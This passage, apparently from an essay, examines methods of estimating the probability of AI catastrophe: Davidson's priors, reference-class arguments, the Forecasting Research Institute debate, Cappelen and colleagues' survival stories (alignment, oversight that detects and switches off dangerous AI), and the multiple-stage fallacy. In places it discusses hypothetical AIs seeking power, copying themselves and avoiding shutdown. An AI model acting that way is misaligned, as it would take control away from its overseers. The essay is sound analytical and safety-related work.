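Davidson chose the range for the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with several reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble it. One contains 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Another contains notable mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He considers all these arguments fairly weak, but they do solve the problem of trial length, because a first-trial probability based on how long such projects take will automatically be lower for a month than for a year.

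Lower first-trial probabilities also make the start date less important. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With 1/300, it rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC would lower it to 0.22%, but Davidson argues that ancient years should count for much less because technology progressed slowly then. When he weights each year by technological progress, the chance is 3.1%.

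The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when trials are years, 8% when he counts research effort, and 15% when he counts computing power, because research and computing were growing fast enough to add many trials before 2036. (One could also count past inventions or species.) He combines these versions, starts with a 10% credence that AGI is impossible, and gives less weight to any version on which AGI would probably have arrived already. His overall estimate is 8%, and other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. He calls many of the inputs highly subjective.

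A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, and called the approach useless. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of independent attempts. He argues that the model is only a convenient way to spread probability over how much time or effort AGI will take, and that other reasonable methods would give similar answers from similar inputs. This answers the objection about trials, but the result still depends on the inputs.

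To see how much the forecast depends on them, we can borrow his figure of 1/300 for AI catastrophe, again only as an illustration. With yearly trials and one virtual success, the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 2.6% if we start counting in 1956 and 3.2% if we start in late 2022, compared with 12.5% and 71% under the earlier formula. The two start dates now give similar results, but with 1/3,000 instead of 1/300, both figures would be about 0.3%.

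Someone who uses this method for AI catastrophe has to justify the first-trial probability. Davidson's most relevant reference class consists of technologies that scientists were trying to build. Scientists aren't trying to cause a catastrophe, so the forecaster would need to find other past cases for comparison.

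## Past inventions or successor species: choosing a base rate

Some past cases that resemble AI make a catastrophe seem very unlikely, while others make it seem almost certain. Scott Alexander gave an example of each in his reply to Tyler Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. Someone could count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, note that none of them killed humanity, and put the risk from AI at about 0%. Someone else could count the dozen or so times an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, such as *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which would put the risk at about 100%.

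Alexander doesn't endorse either figure. People on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and say the only way to win is not to play. He concludes that base rates don't make the question any easier, because we would still need arguments for preferring one to another.

### How solid are the two figures?

Laplace's rule of succession, (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2), makes both figures a little less extreme. With no catastrophes in 100 inventions, it gives 1/102, or about 1%. With 12 replacements in 12 successions, it gives 13/14, or about 93%. The odds of catastrophe are then 1 to 101 based on inventions and 13 to 1 based on species. Moving from the first estimate to the second would take evidence about 1,300 times more likely if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

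Neither count is a plain fact, as the table shows.

| Reference class | Cases | Times the outcome occurred | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions, counting only the greatest | 10 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Inventions, Alexander's count | 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Inventions, counting generously | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Successor species, Alexander's count | 12 | 12 | 92.9% |
| Successor species, if half the predecessors died out for other reasons | 12 | 6 | 50% |
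| Successor species, counting a single clear case | 1 | 1 | 66.7% |

There is no correct number of major inventions, and including enough smaller ones can divide the probability by ten. The count of species depends on claims about human evolution for which Alexander cites no source. The disappearance of the earlier species doesn't show that their successors wiped them out, because a species can also disappear when the climate changes, when it interbreeds with newcomers, or when it gradually evolves into the next species. The twelve cases are also not independent. Only one human species is alive today, but a single late arrival could have removed several of the others, which would be one event rather than several.

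The two classes also count different things. Past inventions show what happened to humanity, and no record of that kind can include human extinction, because we are here to read it. Alexander could get a figure above zero only by counting the extinction of other species. Choosing a reference class therefore also means deciding what counts as the same outcome.

### Why frequencies don't choose the class

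Choosing a base rate involves the reference class problem, which philosophers have discussed since at least 1866, when John Venn raised it in *The Logic of Chance*. Every case belongs to many classes, the outcome is more common in some of them than in others, and we can't tell from the frequencies which class to use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only ten have paid. Ten of the people there are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid. Three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a former scout, and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. (The totals happen to give Alfred away. If he hadn't paid, nine other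 scouts and two other Canadians must have, and that makes eleven people when only ten paid. We rarely know this much about how classes overlap.)

Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its modern form in 1949, advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable data. This helps when one class lies inside another. A life insurer assessing an 80-year-old smoker should use figures for 80-year-old smokers instead of everyone, provided it has enough data on them. But a class of people exactly like the customer would be empty, and the insurer could widen it in many ways.

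AI is in the same position as Alfred. An AI more intelligent than people would be both an invention and, in a loose sense, a more intelligent successor, and neither class contains the other. The narrow class of inventions that are also more intelligent successors has no past members, so we can't use Reichenbach's advice to decide which way to widen it. If we decide that AI is too unusual to compare with anything and apply the rule of succession to the empty class anyway, we get 1/2, which is the fifty-fifty claim.

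Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, proposed in 1977 that a class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the frequency of the outcome. As Roth and Tolbert point out, nobody can verify this with limited data, since there is always another way to divide the class. The frequency of human extinction is zero in every part of the class of inventions, so the class looks perfectly homogeneous, but for the reason already given it would look that way whatever the risk had been.

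Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem isn't limited to people who define probability as frequency, so someone who means P(doom) as a credence can't ignore it. A later article, *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), agrees with him and argues that we need to know which objective considerations should constrain a credence; calling P(doom) a credence doesn't identify them.

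### Mixing the classes

Someone who thinks AI has something in common with both classes might reasonably average them, but she would then have to choose the weights, which almost entirely determine the answer. If she gives the inventions 90% of the weight and the species 10%, she gets 0.9 × 1/102 + 0.1 × 13/14, or about 10.2%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the species. Counting 1,000 inventions instead of 100 would lower the estimate only to 9.4%, while doubling the weight on the species would nearly double it.

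| Weight on inventions | Weight on species | Average of the probabilities | Geometric average of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.9% | 26.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 83.7% | 86.4% |

The last column shows that the method of averaging matters too. Forecasters sometimes combine odds by taking their weighted geometric mean, and with the same weights this gives 2% instead of 10%. The ordinary average is right if the weight of 10% means a 10% credence that AI will behave like a successor species. But then the weight is a claim about AI, and she needs evidence for it that counting inventions and species can't provide.

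Giving every class the same weight doesn't avoid the choice, because it applies the principle of indifference to a list of classes. With only the two classes, she gets 47%. If she adds a class of, say, 50 new weapons, none of which killed humanity, the average drops to 32%, even though all 50 may already have been counted among the inventions.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Alexander. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class and that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of its probability.

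In their view, we can trust a base rate more when the process behind the new event is more like the process behind the old ones. A coin toss is very like earlier coin tosses. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer compares her with, which is accurate enough for insurance. Political events are harder to compare with past ones. A Greek exit from the eurozone would have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, and each of these has its own record. They think AI extinction is much harder still to compare. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

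A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Physics helps them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the main unknowns are how technology will progress and how people will govern it.

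That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and they argue that even an excellent track record can't show that it is reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. So someone could have an excellent record on elections and wars and still answer 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

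The general point holds, but the numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred falls in the range where they differ. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, a few thousand questions would probably be enough under the first rule. That is still a lot of rare events to wait for, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that none of them would be much like AI extinction.

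Their conclusion about policy also depends on the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that principle, anyone who wants to restrict AI must be able to justify the probability they base the restriction on. They don't object to academic forecasts, or to forecasts of milestones such as AI's effects on jobs. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

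Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, which also published the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. This is a good objection to their claim about the effects of restriction. It doesn't affect their principle about who must justify what, but that principle concerns the use of state power and is no evidence that the risk is low.

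Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what a policy would change. We can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. The record of past inventions has the same problem, because it includes all the precautions people took with them.

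Molly Hickman, who worked on forecasting at the website Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one, and that numbers let people say how new evidence would change their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman seems to have slipped, since she calls the change tenfold when it is a thousandfold, but the slip supports her case, because nobody could have noticed the problem if the sceptic had only said "negligible"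 and "more worried".

Her evidence that such forecasts are accurate is less relevant. The Metaculus community's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for political events but deny that it works for AI extinction. An invasion has many more precedents.

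*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's whole essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian epistemology. Bayesians can have a credence about an unprecedented event, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that giving probabilities to unique events is fine in principle. They object that these particular probabilities lack justification, and the rules of Bayesian reasoning allow almost any prior.

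*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a response between the two. It agrees that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and proposes reporting two numbers, "belief" and "plausibility". If we know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, the belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. Reporting both separates what we know from what we can't rule out, though with Alexander's two classes the numbers might be as far apart as 1% and 93%.

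### Eight weeks of argument

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI risk mostly reflect the forecasters' priors. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a relevant study, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 people concerned about it spent April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

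| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The forecasts are for an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This means extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or an economy of less than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the earlier one of AI catastrophe because it excludes futures in which billions of people survive without any control over what happens to them.

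The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell, mainly for reasons other than the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

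The participants seem to have understood one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. They also didn't expect events in the near future to settle their disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, mostly because the concerned participant would become slightly less worried if the answer was no.

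Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups differed partly because they started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. Some sceptics also used a class of arguments, such as earlier alarms about technology, instead of a class of events, and mentioned the fear that computers would fail in 2000.

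The choice of class could explain the whole gap, but the size of its effect doesn't show that it did. If the groups had agreed completely about the evidence, their starting odds would have had to differ by a factor of 333 to produce their initial medians, and the odds from Alexander's two classes differ by a factor of about 1,300. Rosenberg and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these differences for later work, and say they don't know why the groups prefer different ways of reasoning. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the preference might follow from the conclusion, because anyone who expects a break with the past has to rely on theory.

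Other answers suggest that much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. People who relied only on the record of past inventions would be unlikely to arrive at 30%. Assuming that the world changes slowly gives much more reason to expect a later disaster than to expect none.

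Such a small change of mind may not be unusual. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. The Institute studied only 22 people and chose them because they disagreed, so we can't tell from its study how common either starting point is.

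### What would make one class better than another?

The most promising test, which Narayanan and Kapoor use, is whether the same process is at work in the old cases and the new one. Applying it means asking why the outcome did or didn't occur, and whether that reason applies to AI. Humanity may have survived past inventions because they had no goals of their own and people could stop using them. If so, their record is reassuring only to the extent that this remains true of AI. Successor species may have displaced their predecessors because they needed the same food and land, and because natural selection had favoured whatever helped them survive. Developers train AI systems instead of leaving them to natural selection, so the record of successor species is frightening only to the extent that training produces similar behaviour.

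Participants in the Institute's study drew opposite lessons from how people treat other species. One concerned participant expected AI's aims to determine what happens to the planet, much as humans now shape it more than other mammals do. One sceptic asked what evidence there was that any society had ever tried to make cockroaches extinct. Both compared humanity to less intelligent species living alongside people, but large mammals often died out and cockroaches didn't. The overall frequency of extinction in such a varied class is of little use until we know which of the two we would resemble. To find out, we would have to ask whether an AI would need what we need and how hard we would be to get rid of, and we would learn more from the answers than from the frequency.

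A large reference class is better than a small one if both are equally relevant, because chance affects the estimate less. But people usually enlarge a class by admitting less similar cases. Going from 100 inventions to 1,000 cuts the estimated risk about tenfold, though the extra 900 might be things like zips and tin-openers, which nobody expected to threaten humanity. The rule of succession doesn't correct for this, because it gives every case equal weight.

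It would also help to choose the class before knowing what answer it will give, as in a registered report. Alexander could not have done this, since he openly picked his second class to contradict the first. It is hardly possible for AI catastrophe, because everyone already knows that no invention has killed humanity. A forecaster can instead state a rule for choosing classes and test it on many other questions. Roth and Tolbert show why having many predictions helps. If one model gives each of 1,000 hospital patients a 10% chance of being readmitted and another gives each a 40% chance, the hospital can count how many come back and correct whichever model was wrong. They argue that this makes the reference class problem much less serious for large sets of predictions, but that the problem remains for a single case.

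Hickman hopes for something similar with AI. She suggests we are beginning to see whose expectations come true, and so whether AI is more like the arrival of search engines or of nuclear weapons. That would work if people who chose different reference classes also made different predictions about the next few years. But in the Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. Where they agreed, the results can't show which group chose the better class.

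## Splitting the argument into steps or survival stories

Even if no past event resembles an AI catastrophe, some of the steps that would lead to one may have precedents. Governments have banned dangerous technologies before, and developers know how much AI systems have improved with more computing power. A forecaster can therefore split the question into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. This can work well when she knows something about the steps. If she doesn't, and gives each one 50%, her answer depends on how many steps she lists.

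### The same ignorance, from 1.6% to 97%

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first happens, times the probability of the third if the first two happen, and so on. Suppose a boy and his sister each have a 10% chance of catching flu this month, but her chance rises to 50% if he has it. The probability that both catch it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives 1%, which is wrong because they live together and her chance of catching flu depends on whether he has it.

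Now suppose someone knows nothing about AI and answers 50% to every question about it. If we ask her only whether AI will destroy humanity, she says 50%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), discuss an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. With 50% for each premise, the probability of destruction is 25%. The paper also describes four ways in which humanity might survive, and destruction follows only if all four fail. With 50% for each, that happens 6.25% of the time. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* splits the case for catastrophe into six steps, and 50% for each of six steps gives 1.6%. (The 50% is for illustration and isn't Carlsmith's own estimate.)

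Splitting the question can also raise the estimated probability of catastrophe. Suppose we will survive a superintelligence only if it leaves us breathable air, drinkable water, a bearable temperature, safe surroundings and undamaged bodies. If a forecaster gives each of these a 50% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe is 97%.

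| How she splits the question | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 1/2 | 50% |
| Two premises, both needed for catastrophe | (1/2)² | 25% |
| Four ways to survive, all of which must fail | (1/2)⁴ | 6.25% |
| Six steps, all needed for catastrophe | (1/2)⁶ | 1.6% |
| Five conditions, all needed for survival | 1 − (1/2)⁵ | 96.9% |

She knew equally little about AI in every row. The last row looks silly because the five conditions aren't separate. An AI that keeps the air breathable because it wants people to live will presumably keep the water drinkable too. If it would provide either all five or none, they amount to a single condition, and the answer is 50% again. Steps in an argument for catastrophe can overlap in the same way, though the overlap is often harder to notice.

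### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and his co-authors define the destruction of humanity as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of our ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI governs the world but leaves people largely free in their private lives, though some would call that disempowerment. They look ahead a few thousand years, much further than most forecasts of AI risk.

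In the story Cappelen and colleagues call "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy us. They doubt this partly because AI systems could help to improve AI. They also think millions of AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. They acknowledge that larger language models may never learn to plan and that developers may run out of human data for training, but they expect such obstacles to matter more over decades than over thousands of years.

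In the "cultural plateau" survival story, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. Such a ban would be difficult because many people don't believe in the danger, AI is profitable, and a country or company that stops may fall behind its rivals. An accident could change people's minds, but a small one might not be enough, and a larger one is less likely. The Hindenburg disaster put an end to airships, but the paper notes that no such precedent has held back a technology for a thousand years.

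"Alignment" is the story in which AI becomes extremely powerful but has no goals that lead it to destroy us. The AI need not care about people, and one interested only in obscure mathematics might be safe enough. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that AI will meet even this standard. Companies will want AI workers that serve them at other people's expense, and almost any goal requires resources that people also use. If an AI ignored us and left for space, developers would go back to building one they could use. The paper also argues that training AI on people's ratings of its answers offers little hope of achieving alignment.

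The last survival story is "oversight", in which some AIs would destroy us if they could, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. The main difficulty is that this has to keep working. With a 0.1% chance of a fatal lapse each year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. AI could help people make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new capabilities to get ahead of safety from time to time.

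Each story's probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed. The paper compares this to being stranded on an island that two companies might send boats to. If the first company sends one, you leave on it, whether or not the second does too. Your chance of being stuck therefore depends on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't.

Cappelen and colleagues try out several sets of figures:

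| Chance of success if the earlier stories fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

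The strong optimist gives each survival story nine times the probability that the pessimist does, which makes the pessimist's probability of destruction 6,561 times higher. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to the probability of survival, which is only about three times higher for the optimist. A "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story between 5% and 25%, has a P(doom) between 32% and 81%. The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32.

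### How confident does an optimist have to be?

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that people who put it lower must hold strong views about particular survival stories. To show this, they suppose that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75% chance of saving us if the plateaus fail.

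A low P(doom) doesn't require great confidence in any one survival story. Two stories with a 50% chance each already give a 75% chance of survival, and two with about 55% each give 80%. Someone who gives all four stories 53% ends up with a risk just below 5%, and 69% for each brings it below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that the difficulties they describe make even 50% too high for some of the stories. They may be right, but that depends on how serious those difficulties are, which we can't learn from the arithmetic.

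Even if we accept their list, ignorance doesn't require us to give each story 50%. The four stories and destruction make five possible endings, and an equal split among them gives destruction 20%. Giving each story a 50% chance if the earlier ones fail results in 50% for technical plateau, 25% for a ban, 12.5% for alignment, and 6.25% each for oversight and destruction. If alignment came first on the list, it would get 50% instead of 12.5%.

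The list could also be longer. Cappelen and colleagues mention futures in which hostile AIs hold one another in check, or people escape to planets that AI doesn't want, and they treat these as special cases of oversight and alignment. Listing them separately, at 50% each, would cut the 6.25% risk to 1.6%. They suggest that readers could add a category for other survival stories, and see no obvious reason why that would vindicate the strong optimist. But adding a category lowers the risk unless its probability is zero or the other figures change to make room for it.

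### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues have another reason for starting from survival. A natural objection to a story about how AI destroys humanity is that it is speculative. Asking instead how humanity will survive, they argue, "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics", whose own stories may turn out to be just as speculative.

This is a fair response to anyone who thinks survival needs no explanation. But it only affects who has to argue their case first, and can't change the probability. In each survival story, some step on the way to destruction fails, so anyone who gives the story a low probability is making a claim about that step. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, points out that negating the four survival stories would produce four "doom stories". The claim that developers will fail to align AI needs evidence, just as the claim that they will succeed does.

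Svarc mainly argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't given good enough reasons to doubt the alignment story. They expect AIs to favour some people over others and to come into conflict with people. Svarc replies that nation states do both, but we wouldn't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. We would want to know how it might happen, for instance through nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

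The paper also relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Svarc answers that this doesn't establish how much power an AI will seek, or what it will give up to get it. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but it isn't always in his interest to get more. To cast doubt on alignment, the paper would need to defend the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

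Its evidence from existing systems is also thin, according to Svarc. The paper cites research on AI systems that learn the wrong goal despite correct feedback. In one example, a language model asks a needless question before evaluating an expression. The researchers designed many of their examples to show the problem, and said that these gave little information about how common it is in practice. The paper also cites a list of alignment failures, but half of them happened before developers began using the training method it criticises.

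Svarc finds real gaps in the argument, especially in the step from conflict to destruction. But he doesn't show that alignment will succeed, and he says that more worrying examples exist. His comparison with nation states makes AI look safer than it may be, because states consist of people and can't outlive them. A missing mechanism is a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, but how much to lower it is a matter of judgement.

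The model shows how much Svarc's objections could matter. If they persuaded the pessimist in the table to raise her probability for the alignment story from 10% to 50%, her P(doom) would fall from 66% to 36%. If she raised it to 90%, her P(doom) would be 7.3%, even though she still gave each of the other stories 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

About ten years ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to a way of making almost anything seem improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his account, in which people don't change their estimates enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened, and forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough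 list of stages will bring the product close to zero.

Updating properly makes a large difference to the result for the four survival stories. Suppose someone can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist, and gives each an even chance of being right. Each story, considered on its own, then has a 50% chance of working, the average of 90% and 10%. She might multiply the four 50% chances of failure and get a 6.25% chance of destruction. But the chance of destruction is 0.01% if the optimist is right and 65.6% if the pessimist is right. The average is 33%, more than five times her answer.

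She went wrong by ignoring that each failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. If technical plateau fails, the odds are nine to one that the pessimist is right, so the chance that a ban succeeds drops from 50% to 18%. If the ban fails too, alignment has only an 11% chance, and if that fails, oversight has 10%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, because it uses each story's chance given that the earlier ones failed. But someone can read "if the earlier stories fail" at the top of the table and still write down the figure she would have given without that condition.

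People's preference for middling probabilities resembles their tendency towards equal shares in the experiments on partition dependence. If six steps really have a 90% chance each, the chance of all six is 53%, but a cautious person who says 80% each time gets 26%. The same habit makes a chain of unlikely steps seem too likely. Four steps with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of 0.01%, and someone who says 20% each time gets an answer 16 times too high. So choosing middling probabilities makes the conclusion seem less likely only when the steps are fairly likely.

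### The dispute over 2.6%

Harms was responding to a philosophy blogger who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger had argued that the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI is 2.6%. He reached this figure by considering five things that might save us:

| What might save us, if nothing earlier has | Chance that it does |
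|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| A near-disaster leads people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He finds even this figure alarming and thinks the world should be doing much more to prevent a catastrophe.

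Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He said people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. He had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He contrasted his case with a stage-by-stage argument about Donald Trump's chances, in which someone who got through the first three stages would very probably get through the rest.

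He is right that there is nothing wrong with multiplying, and his figures aren't just five guesses of 50% made from ignorance. But he didn't always keep to his own assumptions, as Harms shows. One of his reasons for optimism about better alignment methods is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. Yet by that stage he has already assumed that such training didn't make AI safe, so counting it again raises the chance of rescue without any new evidence. Harms suggests treating all alignment methods as one stage with a 91% chance of success, which is the combined chance from his two 70% stages. That change alone would leave the answer at 2.6%, but it would make the size of the claim easier to see.

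Harms also applies the multiplication to survival. For a near-disaster to save us, AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had remarked that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Applying that to this stage lowers its chance from 60% to 33% and raises the overall risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. A forecaster who splits the path to disaster into stages but treats each rescue as a single step will tend to underestimate the risk, because a rescue can also need several things to go right.

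The list also leaves out other ways catastrophe could happen. Harms mentions people using an obedient AI to do something terrible, a single rogue AI succeeding although most others are safe, and a gradual loss of power to AIs that outcompete us, and he adds that there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think catastrophe can happen in many ways, while survival needs everything to go right. Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse an 8% probability, separately from his five stages, which makes it three times as likely as the catastrophe those stages describe. The combined probability is between 10% and 11%.

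Harms shows that this point can also be taken too far. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows little about 2093 might say that a 99% chance of surviving that year feels reasonable. If she says the same about every year, the risk over the century comes to 63%. Cappelen and colleagues' worry about oversight has the same form, since they expect small risks to build up over thousands of years. Their argument is good only if we have a reason to think that the risk in a typical year won't fall to almost nothing. The reason they give is that new capabilities will keep getting ahead of safety measures, but it's hard to know how often that would happen or how dangerous it would be.

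Harms would replace the five stages with two: we might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a near-disaster, or we might build it and things might still be fine. Merging stages can't change the answer if someone's figures are consistent. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 97% chance that things turn out fine once superintelligent agents exist. If he would have given a lower figure if asked directly, he has two estimates to reconcile. The longer list may have reminded him of real safeguards, or it may only have given him more numbers to multiply. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed, but he bases that view on his doubts about alignment, and the number of stages doesn't show whether those doubts are justified.

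### When splitting helps

Splitting the question makes sense when we have different evidence about different steps. Research on how AI improves with computing power bears on technical plateau. The history of international agreements, such as the ban on chemical weapons, bears on cultural plateau. Experiments on how AI systems behave after training bear on alignment. Few people know all three subjects well, so a forecaster could ask different experts about each.

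Splitting the argument can also show people where they disagree and what to do about the risk. The "alignment fan" and the "cultural plateau fan" both think the risk is high, but they would spend money differently. Cappelen and colleagues argue that someone who mainly hopes for a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one, while someone who mainly hopes for oversight should work on detecting and disabling dangerous AI. These recommendations depend on which survival stories are more promising, and they could be sensible even if nobody trusted the final P(doom).

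A forecaster can test whether a step should have its own probability by asking whether any evidence would change her estimate for that step alone. News of a treaty might raise her estimate for a ban without affecting her estimate for alignment. It is much harder to think of evidence that would make her more confident that a superintelligence will leave us air but no more confident that it will leave us water.

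She can also split a step again and check whether her total stays the same. An engineer whose records show that a pump fails once in every 100 starts may not know how many failures come from the motor and how many from the valve, but will choose figures for the two parts that fit the one in 100. Someone who knows nothing about pumps and says 50% for the whole pump and for each part runs into the contradiction that Wiblin pointed out in 50% estimates of nuclear war.

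## Counting the goals an AI could have

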